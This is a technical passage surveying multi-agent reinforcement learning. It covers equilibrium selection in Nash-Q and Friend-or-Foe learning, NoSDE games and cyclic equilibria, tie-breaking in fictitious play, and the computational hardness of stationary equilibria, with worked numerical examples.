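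Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, a collision gives −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. In two equilibria, one agent takes the clear route and has an expected return of about 98, while the other tries the barrier and has an expected return of about 49. In a third, each agent steps sideways onto the clear route with a probability of about 97% and otherwise tries the barrier. Both then have an expected return of only about 49, because they keep colliding.

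Hu and Wellman found that learning consistently converged in the first game, which has one equilibrium Q-function, and sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) reports that learning converged 79% of the time in the second game. Every equilibrium of the first game is a global optimum for the whole game, but this doesn't guarantee that every stage game during learning has a global optimum. None of the deterministic equilibria in the second game is a global optimum or a saddle point.

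This suggests that Nash-Q can converge despite violations of the condition when all the equilibria have the same values. But two small games are weak evidence, and they also differ in other ways, such as the random barriers. Failure also isn't inevitable when a game has several equilibrium Q-functions. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* introduced a variant called Delayed Nash Q-learning, which converged every time in both games, taking an average of 445,640 steps in the first and 485,460 in the second.

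Hu and Wellman also checked whether the agents ended up on a joint optimal path, which matters more in practice than whether their Q-tables converged. The agents were more likely to reach one with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. Both agents did better when at least one of them used Nash-Q than when neither did.

### A single-state test

A later experiment, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014), gave much worse results in a game with only one state. Two agents repeatedly played the game below, with a discount factor of 0.8. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and agent 1's payoff is listed first.

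| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, both agents play C and get 1 each, which is a global optimum. In the other, each chooses between A and B with equal probability and gets ½ on average. This second equilibrium is a saddle point, because an agent that mixes A and B equally gets at least ½ on average whatever the other does. Over the whole repeated game, the first equilibrium is worth 5 to each agent and the second is worth 2.5.

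Prasad and colleagues compared Nash-Q and Friend-Q with their own method, ON-SGSP. Instead of computing an equilibrium at each step, an ON-SGSP agent estimates the value of its current policy and gradually adjusts the policy. The direction of adjustment is chosen so that the only stable end points are Nash equilibria. Each method had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds:

| Result | Nash-Q | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
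|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillated or ended off equilibrium | 95% | 40% | 0% |
| Mixed equilibrium, ½ each | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| Both play C, 1 each | 3% | 60% | 1% |

ON-SGSP was the most reliable at finding an equilibrium, but it almost always found the worse one. Its agents ended up averaging about 0.5 per round. The Friend-Q agents must have averaged at least 0.6, since they got 1 each in 60% of runs and no payoff is negative. ON-SGSP therefore did better only if the aim is to reach any equilibrium rather than to earn a high reward.

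Friend-Q fails because the two agents can aim for different joint actions. Five of the nine joint actions give agent 1 its maximum of 1, and it plays C in only one of them. Agent 2 has a similar five-way tie. If agent 1 aims for (A, A) and agent 2 aims for (A, B), they play (A, B) and agent 1 gets 0. Foe-Q would avoid this problem, because mixing A and B equally is the only strategy that guarantees ½. With enough exploration, Foe-Q should reach the same equilibrium as ON-SGSP, but Prasad and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it has to solve a linear program at every step.

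It is less clear why Nash-Q did so badly. The description of the test doesn't specify which equilibrium Nash-Q used when there were several. If it sometimes used the one worth 5 and sometimes the one worth 2.5, entries updated at different times would contain inconsistent estimates of future value. So the result is evidence against one implementation of Nash-Q, and a different selection rule might have done better.

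The game also shows how quickly the convergence condition can fail. Suppose all Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is ½, and the agents first play (A, A) and then (A, B). After the first round, agent 1's Q-value for (A, A) is ½. After the second, agent 2's Q-value for (A, B) is ½. Agent 1's highest Q-value is now at (A, A) and agent 2's is at (A, B), so the stage game has no global optimum, even though the actual payoffs have one.

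### Who picks the equilibrium?

Shoham and colleagues object that Nash-Q assumes part of the problem is already solved. When several optimal equilibria exist, the agents need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices, and it is then unclear why they should use learning to coordinate at all. They also question whether picking a unique equilibrium in each stage game would justify playing it, since the agents are playing a longer game. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), a sequel, listed the attempts to extend Q-learning to general-sum games among the field's "frustrating dead ends".

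If one team builds all the agents, it can make them choose the same equilibrium by giving them the same selection rule, equilibrium solver, starting tables and learning rates. Since every agent observes all the actions and rewards, they all do the same computation on the same data. Their tables therefore stay identical, and they pick the same equilibrium in every state without communicating. *Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks* (2020), which combines these methods with neural networks, compares two selection rules for breaking ties: a greedy rule and a rule that favours the socially optimal equilibrium.

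This reply works for teams of agents under common control, which the 2003 critique recognises as a legitimate subject of research. But it weakens the case for using Nash equilibria. As Shoham and colleagues note, agents that must follow a prescribed algorithm can't deviate, so equilibrium analysis has no role. In Chicken, a designer who controls both vehicles can make them both swerve for a total payoff of 12, while either deterministic equilibrium yields only 9. The designer needs an equilibrium only if the agents might depart from the plan, and agents that can do this might also ignore the selection rule.

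*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) argues that most update rules in this family of algorithms require coordination and heavy computation, so it is more natural to view them as ways of computing an equilibrium than as a description of how self-interested agents would learn. On that view, a common selection rule is unobjectionable because it is part of the computation, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. Two hunters who always choose the equilibrium with the highest payoffs share a fixed rule, yet their values still jump from 4 to 3 when t rises from 3.99 to 4.01.

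## Can a fixed selection rule find an equilibrium in every game?

A selection rule takes the Q-values in a state and returns one equilibrium of the stage game. The Nash-Q convergence condition covers only cases where this choice doesn't affect the values. Zinkevich and colleagues showed in 2005 that outside those cases, there are games in which every such rule fails to find an equilibrium, even if the agent starts with the correct Q-values. These games still have equilibria, because Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, though these may have to randomise, as Hansen and Nie (2025) recount in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*.

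### A game with two states

The counterexample has two players and two states. Only Player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only Player 2 has a choice in state 2. The player with the choice can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other one. The discount factor is ¾.

| Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps (state 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends (state 1) | 0 | 3 |
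| Player 2 keeps (state 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends (state 2) | 0 | 0 |

With this discount factor, a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4. We can now find each player's best reply to each deterministic policy of the other:

- If Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 gets 4 by keeping and ¾ × 12 = 9 by sending, so it sends.
- If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 gets 4 by keeping. If it always sends, its rewards alternate between 0 and 3, which is worth about 5.14, so it sends.
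- If Player 2 always sends, Player 1 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by always sending, so it keeps.
- If Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by sending, so it keeps.

For every pair of deterministic policies, one player can do better by switching. There is also no equilibrium in which only one player randomises, because the best reply to a deterministic policy in this game is always a single action. Both players must therefore randomise in any equilibrium, and a player will do so only if its two actions are equally good.

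Let V₁(1) and V₁(2) be Player 1's values in the two states, and let q be the probability that Player 2 sends. Keeping is worth 1 + ¾V₁(1) to Player 1, and this must equal V₁(1), so V₁(1) = 4. Sending is worth ¾V₁(2), which must also equal 4, so V₁(2) = 16/3. But V₁(2) also depends on what Player 2 does:

V₁(2) = q(0 + ¾ × 4) + (1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) = 7 − 4q

Setting this equal to 16/3 gives q = 5/12.

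The same steps for Player 2 give V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. If Player 1 sends with probability p, then

V₂(1) = p(3 + ¾ × 4) + (1 − p)(0 + ¾ × 16/3) = 4 + 2p,

so p = 2/3. These are the only probabilities that work, so the game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. Each player's probability makes the *other* player indifferent.

Zinkevich and colleagues found the need for randomness surprising. In matching pennies, a player randomises to hide its choice from an opponent who moves at the same time. Here the players take turns and see everything, so neither has a choice to hide.

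### Friend-VI and Foe-VI

Both forms of Friend-or-Foe value iteration converge on this game, as they always do, but neither finds the equilibrium.

With Friend-VI, Player 1 assumes that Player 2 will keep the game in state 2, where Player 1 gets 3 per round, so it computes a value of 9 in state 1 and sends. Player 2 assumes that Player 1 will always send, and also sends. Player 2's assumption is correct, so it gets the return it computed. Player 1 gets 0 in every round, although keeping would be worth 4 to it.

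With Foe-VI, Player 1 assumes that Player 2 would send the game straight back, so Player 1 keeps and computes a value of 4. Player 2 assumes that Player 1 will keep, which would leave Player 2 with nothing in state 1, so Player 2 keeps too. Player 2 is again right about Player 1. Player 1 gets the guaranteed 4 but could have got 9 by sending, because Player 2 keeps.

Both outputs are deterministic, so anyone who watched a few rounds could predict the next action. But in each case Player 1 would gain by changing its policy, and it would switch if it started learning from Player 2's actual behavior. The prediction is therefore reliable only while Player 1's policy stays fixed.

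### The same Q-values with different equilibria

In the stationary equilibrium, Player 1's Q-values for keeping and sending in state 1 are both 4, and so are Player 2's in state 2. Every way of randomising between two tied actions is an equilibrium of the stage game, so even a cleverer selection rule would have to pick exactly the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 from infinitely many options.

A small change to the game shows why no rule can do this reliably. Suppose we raise two of Player 1's rewards by ¼: the one for sending and the one it gets when Player 2 keeps. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

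| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward for sending | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1's reward when Player 2 keeps | 3 | 3.25 |
| Probability that Player 2 sends | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| Player 1's value in state 2 | 16/3 | 5 |
| Player 1's Q-value for sending | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0.25 + 3.75 = 4 |
| Player 1's Q-value when Player 2 keeps | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3.25 + 3.75 = 7 |

All the other Q-values also stay the same. Player 2 now sends more often, which lowers the value of state 2, but the higher immediate rewards exactly offset this. The two games therefore have identical equilibrium Q-values but different equilibria. A selection rule that uses only Q-values must return the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them, and in both if it breaks the ties deterministically.

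Zinkevich and colleagues call this kind of game NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They proved that every NoSDE game has such a partner, with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. The theorem covers rules based on Nash or correlated equilibria, because when only one player chooses at a time, both kinds of rule reduce to picking that player's best action.

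The theorem does not rule out methods that use more information. In the example, Player 1's value in state 2 is 7 − 4q, so an agent that stored the correct state values alongside the Q-values could work out q. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it.

Another option is to use the history of the Q-values. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2019) gave each state its own copy of a no-regret algorithm, which treats successive Q-values as rewards. A no-regret algorithm adjusts its action probabilities so that, on average, it does about as well as the best single action in hindsight. The paper tested six of these algorithms on a NoSDE game. Two reached the stationary equilibrium, in which Player 1 sends two thirds of the time. The other four kept cycling, and even their average policies settled on the wrong probabilities.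 The result is experimental, with no proof, and each player could see the other's current policy during training. One of the two successful algorithms also needed a stronger setting than its theory calls for.

A third approach is to look for a different kind of solution. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) assumes risk-averse agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. Under the paper's conditions, the stage games determine the policy and Q-learning converges to a unique solution, but that solution generally isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

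### Cyclic equilibria

Suppose we run value iteration on the original two-state game anyway, starting with all values at 0 and letting each player take its better action. From the first sweep on, the policies repeat in a cycle of five. The two actions never tie during this run, so a different tie-breaking rule would not change the cycle.

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the cycle itself as the solution. A cyclic policy is a list of stationary policies that the players follow in order, one per round, before starting again. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage, in any state. Since each sweep treats the previous sweep's policy as what happens next, the players have to follow the list in reverse order:

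| Stage | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Sends |
| 2 | Sends | Sends |
| 3 | Sends | Keeps |
| 4 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 5 | Keeps | Keeps |

Play soon settles into a five-round cycle in which Player 2 sends in stage 1, Player 1 immediately sends back in stage 2, and Player 2 keeps for the next three rounds. Player 1 is willing to send because three rewards of 3 follow, and Player 2 is willing to send because it gets 3 one round later. In each cycle, Player 1 gets 9 and Player 2 gets 6.

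The cycle is also better for each player in the state it controls. At every stage, Player 1 can expect at least 5.19 in state 1 and Player 2 at least 4.28 in state 2, compared with 4 for each in the stationary equilibrium.

A counterpart can predict an agent that follows a cycle only if it knows the list of policies and the current stage. The state alone isn't enough, since Player 1 keeps in three of the five stages and sends in the other two. Zinkevich and colleagues imagine a referee with a clock who announces the stage. If we count the clock reading as part of the state, this cycle becomes an ordinary deterministic policy. In games with simultaneous moves, the policy at a given stage may be random. A counterpart that knows the stage can then forecast only probabilities, unless it also sees the signal used to draw the actions.

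The players must also agree on which stage of the cycle they are in. If Player 1 is one stage behind, it keeps for a round before sending the game back. Player 1 then gets 7 every five rounds instead of 9, and Player 2 gets 5 instead of 6. Two agents could easily fall out of step this way if they computed the same cycle but started it at different times.

Cyclic equilibria had already appeared in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997), which describes a three-player game where they are the only equilibria. That game can't be a finite discounted one, since those always have a stationary equilibrium.

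### How often value iteration fails

The two-state game was built to be difficult, so Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one fixed next state, and the discount factor was again ¾.

They first generated 1,000 turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration usually found a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it didn't, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration didn't find. When cycles of up to 100 policies also counted as convergence, it converged in 99.99% of games.

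Simultaneous moves made stationary equilibria harder to find. In 26% of the largest games (ten states and three actions per player), none of eight methods, including Friend-VI and Foe-VI, converged to a stationary equilibrium. Value iteration that always selected the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

These games are small, and their random rewards may not resemble those in real applications. But the high success rate has some theoretical support. The values stay within fixed bounds, so two sweeps must eventually produce nearly the same values, and the policies between them then form an approximate cyclic equilibrium. This argument doesn't limit how long that takes or how long the cycle is. Zinkevich and colleagues' proof that value iteration finds an exact cycle covers only NoSDE games.

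### When tie-breaking stops play from settling

Tie-breaking does not contribute to the cycling in the two-state game, but it alone can cause cycling in fictitious play, an older learning method. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action and plays a best reply to those frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games, the observed frequencies always approach the set of equilibria, but they may keep moving within that set if it contains more than one point.

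*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) begins with a player whose two actions always have a payoff of 0. The actions tie in every round, so the tie-breaking rule determines which one the player picks. If the player always picks the first action, its frequency goes to 1. If the player picks at random, each action's frequency goes to ½. Under some deterministic rules, the frequencies never converge. One such rule uses the fraction of rounds in which the player has picked the second action, reduced to lowest terms. The player picks the second action if the numerator is odd and the first if it is even, with exceptions when the fraction is 0 or 1. The fraction then returns to both ½ and ⅔ infinitely often.

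This raises the hope that a sensible rule would always make play settle. Moon proved that in some games no rule does. In the simplest example, Player 1 chooses a row and receives the amount shown from Player 2, who chooses a column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

In equilibrium, Player 2 always plays Right, and Player 1 can play Top with any probability from ¼ to ¾. Suppose Player 1 has been playing Top and its frequency is between these limits. Player 2 replies with Right, which gives Player 1 the same payoff for either row. Player 1 therefore has no reason to switch, and the frequency of Top keeps rising. Once it passes ¾, Player 2 does better with Middle, which makes Bottom better for Player 1. Player 1 eventually switches to Bottom, and the frequency of Top falls until it is below ¼, where the reverse happens.

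Each crossing also takes longer than the last. If Player 1 plays only Bottom, the total number of rounds has to triple for the frequency of Top to fall from ¾ to ¼. Player 1 therefore repeats the same action for longer each time, which makes its next action easy to guess even though its long-run frequencies never settle.

Moon's theorem applies when a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region with some width, all of them give every action a positive probability, and the player's initial frequencies lie outside that region. The result also affects when to stop training, because a player that waited for its frequencies to stop moving would never stop training, even though those frequencies were approaching the set of equilibria.

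Tie-breaking also matters for speed. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error in fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014, but only for tie-breaking chosen to slow the process down. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the weaker version, in which players break ties in a fixed order or no ties occur. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) gives games where the error shrinks like 1/t^c, with c > 0 as close to zero as one likes, again with fixed tie-breaking.

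### How hard is it to compute a stationary equilibrium?

A fixed rule could still select a stationary equilibrium in every game if it took the whole game as input instead of only the Q-values. The indifference calculation for the two-state game did this. The obstacle in larger games is the amount of computation.

Computer scientists measure this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. In the problem that defines the class, a short program describes an enormous network of one-way paths. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's length. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class.

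A Markov perfect equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium that holds from every starting state. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that approximating one is PPAD-complete. The hardness was expected, because a Markov game with one state can already encode any one-shot game. Their main contribution was to show that adding states doesn't put the problem in a harder class.

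Turn-taking doesn't make the problem easy either, even though it removes the need to solve a one-shot game in each state. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that turn-taking games remain PPAD-hard, though some can be solved in polynomial time with extra restrictions on the rewards. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves hardness for just two players. Hansen and Nie later proved that the two-player turn-taking problem is PPAD-complete, and that it stays hard even if each player can gain up to about 0.0006 by deviating, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. They also found three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers, which a program that works with fractions can't represent exactly.

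Correlated equilibria are easier to compute in one-shot games, but Daskalakis and colleagues found that even a weaker version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, is PPAD-hard to compute if the policy has to be stationary. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent decides whether to obey before it sees its instruction. If the policy can change from step to step, an algorithm can find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time by working backwards from a distant final step. The agents then need to know what step they are on, as they do with cyclic equilibria.

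Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the hardness persists even if only one player controls how the state changes. In these games, however, no-regret learning can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium if a shared random draw at the start assigns each agent a stationary policy for the whole game. A counterpart that doesn't know the draw can't tell in advance which policy the agent will follow.

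All these hardness results concern the worst case, and some classes of games are much easier. Besides games with identical or opposed interests, these include zero-sum games on a star-shaped network, where one central player interacts separately with each of the others. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that value iteration computes a stationary equilibrium efficiently in these games if the discount factor is fixed, but that finding one is intractable on other network shapes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, has no counterpart for general-sum Markov games as a whole and works only in such special classes.

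## Where are ties between equilibria actually broken?

Friend-or-Foe value iteration avoids the difficulty of computing a stationary equilibrium because its update doesn't select an equilibrium. The Friend update only computes the highest Q-value in each state, which is unique even if several joint actions attain it. The agent breaks any tie between these actions later, when it has to act, and the method doesn't specify how.

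### One value, several policies

In the driving game, the highest Q-value is 1, and both "left, left" and "right, right" have it. The convergence proof uses only the maximum, so a programmer could change the tie-breaking rule after every sweep and the values would still converge to the same numbers at the same speed.

In Hu and Wellman's first grid game, many pairs of routes are equally good equilibria, so an agent can learn every value in the game correctly and still not know which route its partner will take.

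Bab and Brafman (2008) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* that the original Friend-Q algorithm has no explicit mechanism for agreeing on one of several optimal joint actions. In practice, the choice depends on the code. Many programs search the table in order and keep the first entry with the highest value, while others pick at random from the tied entries.

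With Friend-Q, early exploration can also break a tie between equilibria. Suppose that two joint actions each pay 1 and end the game, their Q-values start at 0, and the learning rate is ½. If the agents have tried the first joint action three times and the second once, the Q-values are 0.875 and 0.5. The agents then prefer the first, so they choose it more often and its Q-value stays higher.

Foe-VI also computes a unique value that several strategies may attain. In the game from Moon's paper, where Player 1 chooses Top with probability p, the linear program maximises v subject to p ≥ v, 1 − p ≥ v and ¼ ≥ v. The maximum is v = ¼, and every p from ¼ to ¾ attains it, so the agent's strategy depends on the solver. The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, returns p = ¼ or p = ¾. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the region,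 usually ends near p = ½.

All these strategies guarantee ¼, so a Foe agent's security value doesn't depend on the solver, but its actual payoff may. Against an opponent that always plays Left, the agent averages ¾ with p = ¾ but only ¼ with p = ¼.

### How identical code can fail

Giving both agents the same deterministic code solves the problem in the driving game if both programs list left before right, since both then find "left, left" first. It can fail when the agents need to do different things.

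Suppose two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Two robots at a narrow doorway face a similar problem, because one has to go first. Each agent runs Friend-VI with a discount factor of 0.9 and stores its own action first in its table:

| Own action | Other agent's action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
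| B | B | 9 |

Each agent scans the table from the top, finds the first 10 in the second row, and plays A, expecting the other to play B. Both therefore play A and earn 0 in every round. They run identical code on identical tables, and their Q-values are correct for a pair that coordinates from the next round on.

As in the stag hunt, more experience wouldn't help. Each time both agents play A and fail, the table already has the correct value for that outcome, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't change.

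An agreed order of players solves this problem. If both tables list agent 1's action first, both agents find "agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B" before the alternative, and each plays its part. The agents need to agree on who is agent 1, and they can't work this out from the payoffs because the game is symmetric. A designer can assign numbers in advance, or the agents can establish a common order of players and actions in a preliminary phase before they start learning, as Bab and Brafman describe. Agents built by different teams may have no such arrangement.

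Random tie-breaking avoids permanent failure, but it can lead to low rewards. Two agents who each toss a coin in every round succeed half the time, and the odds are worse with more agents or more options. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, describe a game in which three agents each have three actions. All three receive 10 if they choose actions with the same number, 5 if they choose three different numbers, and −20 otherwise. Three joint actions tie for best. If each agent picks one of them at random, all three agree only one time in nine, and they average about −11 per round even though they know the game perfectly.

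### Learned values almost never tie exactly

An agreed order for breaking ties helps only if the agents detect the tie. Agents that learn from experience estimate the Q-values, and two estimates are rarely equal even if the true values are. The agent then picks the option with the higher estimate and never applies the tie-breaking rule.

How often this leads two agents to the same choice depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the true values of two joint actions differ by d, and each agent's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between one agent's two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The agent therefore picks the better option with probability

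p = Φ(d / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Two agents pick the same option with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| True gap d | Each agent picks the better option | Two agents agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| σ | 76% | 64% |
| 2σ | 92% | 86% |
| 3σ | 98% | 97% |

More training reduces the estimation error σ, so any fixed gap d between the true values becomes larger relative to the error. But if two options have the same true value, d is 0 and the agents agree only half the time, however accurate their estimates become. With ten tied options, they would agree 10% of the time.

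Wang and Sandholm identified this problem with agreed orders. If agents receive payoffs with separate noise, they "may never perceive a tie". Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, treats every joint action within a small margin of the best as tied. The margin shrinks as the agents gather data, but more slowly than the estimation errors do, so it eventually contains all the optimal joint actions and no others.

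To choose among the tied joint actions, each agent then looks at a random sample of recent rounds. If the sample contains an optimal joint action, and everything the other agents did in the sample fits a single optimal joint action, the agent repeats its part of the most recent optimal one. Otherwise, it plays a best response to the frequencies in the sample, choosing at random if several responses are equally good. Agents that first match by chance can therefore keep playing the same joint action. Wang and Sandholm proved that the agents reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any Markov game where they all have the same expected rewards. This guarantee applies only in the long run, and until then a joint action near the edge of the margin may count as tied for one agent but not for another.

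A margin can also make coordination harder. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between learning agents and models of human players. Its agents randomise when the values of their two best actions differ by less than 0.1, using a softmax rule that gives better actions a higher probability. With two actions whose values differ by 0.09, this rule picks the better one only about 52% of the time. At a difference of 0.11, the agent always picks the better one, apart from occasional exploration. A tiny change in a learned value can therefore switch an agent from choosing almost at random to almost always choosing the same action. Randomising near a tie makes sense in matching pennies, but two drivers who randomised would often crash.

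### When the agents share their errors

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Bab and Brafman studied the opposite case, in which both agents learn from the same data and keep identical tables, so they make the same errors and always agree about which joint actions look best.

One of Bab and Brafman's test games is a version of Hu and Wellman's first grid game with a shared reward of 48 when both agents reach their goals. The shortest solution takes four steps, and the game has 11 optimal equilibria. Bab and Brafman ran each version of Friend-Q 100 times, for ten million rounds per run. The agents learned an optimal policy in 62 runs with no coordination mechanism, but in only 49 with a shared order over joint actions.

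This difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the shared order clearly didn't bring the large improvement one might expect. Bab and Brafman explain that the learned values of optimal actions are rarely equal, so the order breaks few ties later in training. Early in training, agents that fail to coordinate try joint actions they would otherwise have missed.

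Coordinating exploration made a much larger difference. When the agents also explored at the same time and always chose the least-tried joint action, they learned an optimal policy in all 100 runs. When they explored at the same time without agreeing on what to try, they learned one in only 47 runs.

A second game shows that exploration can select an equilibrium even without a tie. Two agents have to move a heavy object together. Moving it to one corner takes three steps and gives a reward of 27, while moving it to the other takes eight steps and gives 80, which is slightly more per step. Agents with a shared order but separate exploration settled on the nearer corner in every run. They usually discovered it first, and could then find the better corner only if both happened to explore at the same time. Agents that coordinated their exploration found the better corner in all 100 runs.

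### Greenwald and Hall's grid games

Greenwald and Hall (2003), in the original conference paper on correlated Q-learning, tested what happens when Friend-Q agents learn the right values but choose their actions separately. The first two games used Hu and Wellman's layouts, one with separate goals and one with a shared goal and barriers. Each agent gained 100 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for colliding with the other.

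After training, each pair of agents played for 10,000 moves and started a new game whenever one ended. The table gives the two agents' average scores over the games they finished, if any, with the number of finished games in brackets.

| Method | Separate goals | Shared goal with barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100, 100 (2,500) | 49, 100 (3,333) |
| Friend-Q | −10,000, −10,000 (0) | −10,000, −10,000 (0) |
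| Foe-Q | 0, 0 (0) | 67, 68 (3,003) |
| Correlated-Q, utilitarian | 100, 100 (2,500) | 50, 100 (3,333) |
| Correlated-Q, egalitarian | 100, 100 (2,500) | 51, 100 (3,333) |
| Correlated-Q, republican | 100, 100 (2,500) | 100, 49 (3,333) |

In the first game, Friend-Q learns the values of the coordination equilibria, but its agents failed because they chose their parts from different equilibria. For example, the left agent can move along the bottom row and then up while the right agent moves up and then along the top row. The mirror image of this plan is equally good. If each agent follows the plan in which it moves along the bottom row, both try to enter the bottom middle cell, collide and stay where they are. Their policies are deterministic and the state hasn't changed, so they do the same thing again. A score of −10,000 means that they collided on every move.

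In the second game, Friend-Q failed for a different reason. Each agent does best by taking the clear route through the bottom middle cell while the other stays out of the way. Each expects the other to stay out, so both enter the cell. The values are wrong because the agents can't both get what they expect. A better tie-breaking rule would have fixed the failure in the first game but not this one.

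Foe-Q agents avoided collisions in both games. In the first, they stayed away from the middle and never reached their goals, because an opponent that wanted to block them could. In the second, both went straight up through the barriers. Each agent gets through half the time on each attempt, and whoever gets through first wins. There are three equally likely ways for at least one agent to get through, and each agent gets through in two of them, which explains the scores of about 67. Their behavior isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could have taken the clear route and scored 100.

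### What the correlated-Q rules choose

Correlated Q-learning replaces the Nash equilibrium in Nash-Q with a correlated equilibrium. A stage game usually has infinitely many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall defined four rules for selecting one. The table applies these rules to Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier.

| Rule | What it maximises | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The agents' total payoff | 5.25 each on average |
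| Egalitarian | The payoff of the worse-off agent | 5.25 each on average |
| Republican | The payoff of the better-off agent | 7 and 2, or 2 and 7 |
| Libertarian | Each agent's own payoff, separately | Both stay and get 0 |

In Chicken, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules both choose a signal that tells the drivers to swerve together half the time and tells each driver to swerve alone a quarter of the time. The republican rule leaves a tie between two equilibria. The libertarian rule has each agent play its part in its own favourite equilibrium, and in this game the combined actions aren't an equilibrium.

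Even the first two rules can leave ties. In the driving game, "left, left" and "right, right" have the same total, minimum and maximum, so none of the rules breaks the tie.

Correlated-Q avoided this problem in the grid games because a central mechanism chose the equilibrium and gave each agent its part. Both agents scored 100 in the first game under all four rules. Friend-Q agents could have done the same if a central mechanism had picked one of their optimal joint actions. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of central coordination more than that of correlated equilibria.

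In a later technical report, *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved that certain variants of the method converge to stationary correlated equilibrium policies in zero-sum and common-interest Markov games. Even so, agents that act separately in a common-interest game need to agree on one equilibrium.

### Fixed tie-breaking in deep Q-networks

*Resolving Implicit Coordination in Multi-Agent Deep RL with Deep Q-Networks* tested whether agents could coordinate without a central mechanism if they resolved multiple equilibria by deterministic rules. Deep Q-networks are neural networks that estimate Q-values, which lets agents learn in games with too many states for a table. In each state, the Nash-Q agents looked for deterministic equilibria of the stage game. If they found several, they used one of two rules:

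- With the greedy rule, each agent plays its part of the equilibrium that has the highest Q-value for itself.
- With the max-sum rule, each agent plays its part of the equilibrium with the highest total Q-value.

An example in the paper shows how the greedy rule can go wrong. In one equilibrium, agent 1 moves down and agent 2 moves left, which is worth 20 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 2. In the other, both move right, which is worth 2 and 12. Each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, so agent 1 moves down and agent 2 moves right, which is worth only 1 and 0. The max-sum rule would have chosen the first equilibrium, because its total of 31 is higher than the second's 14.

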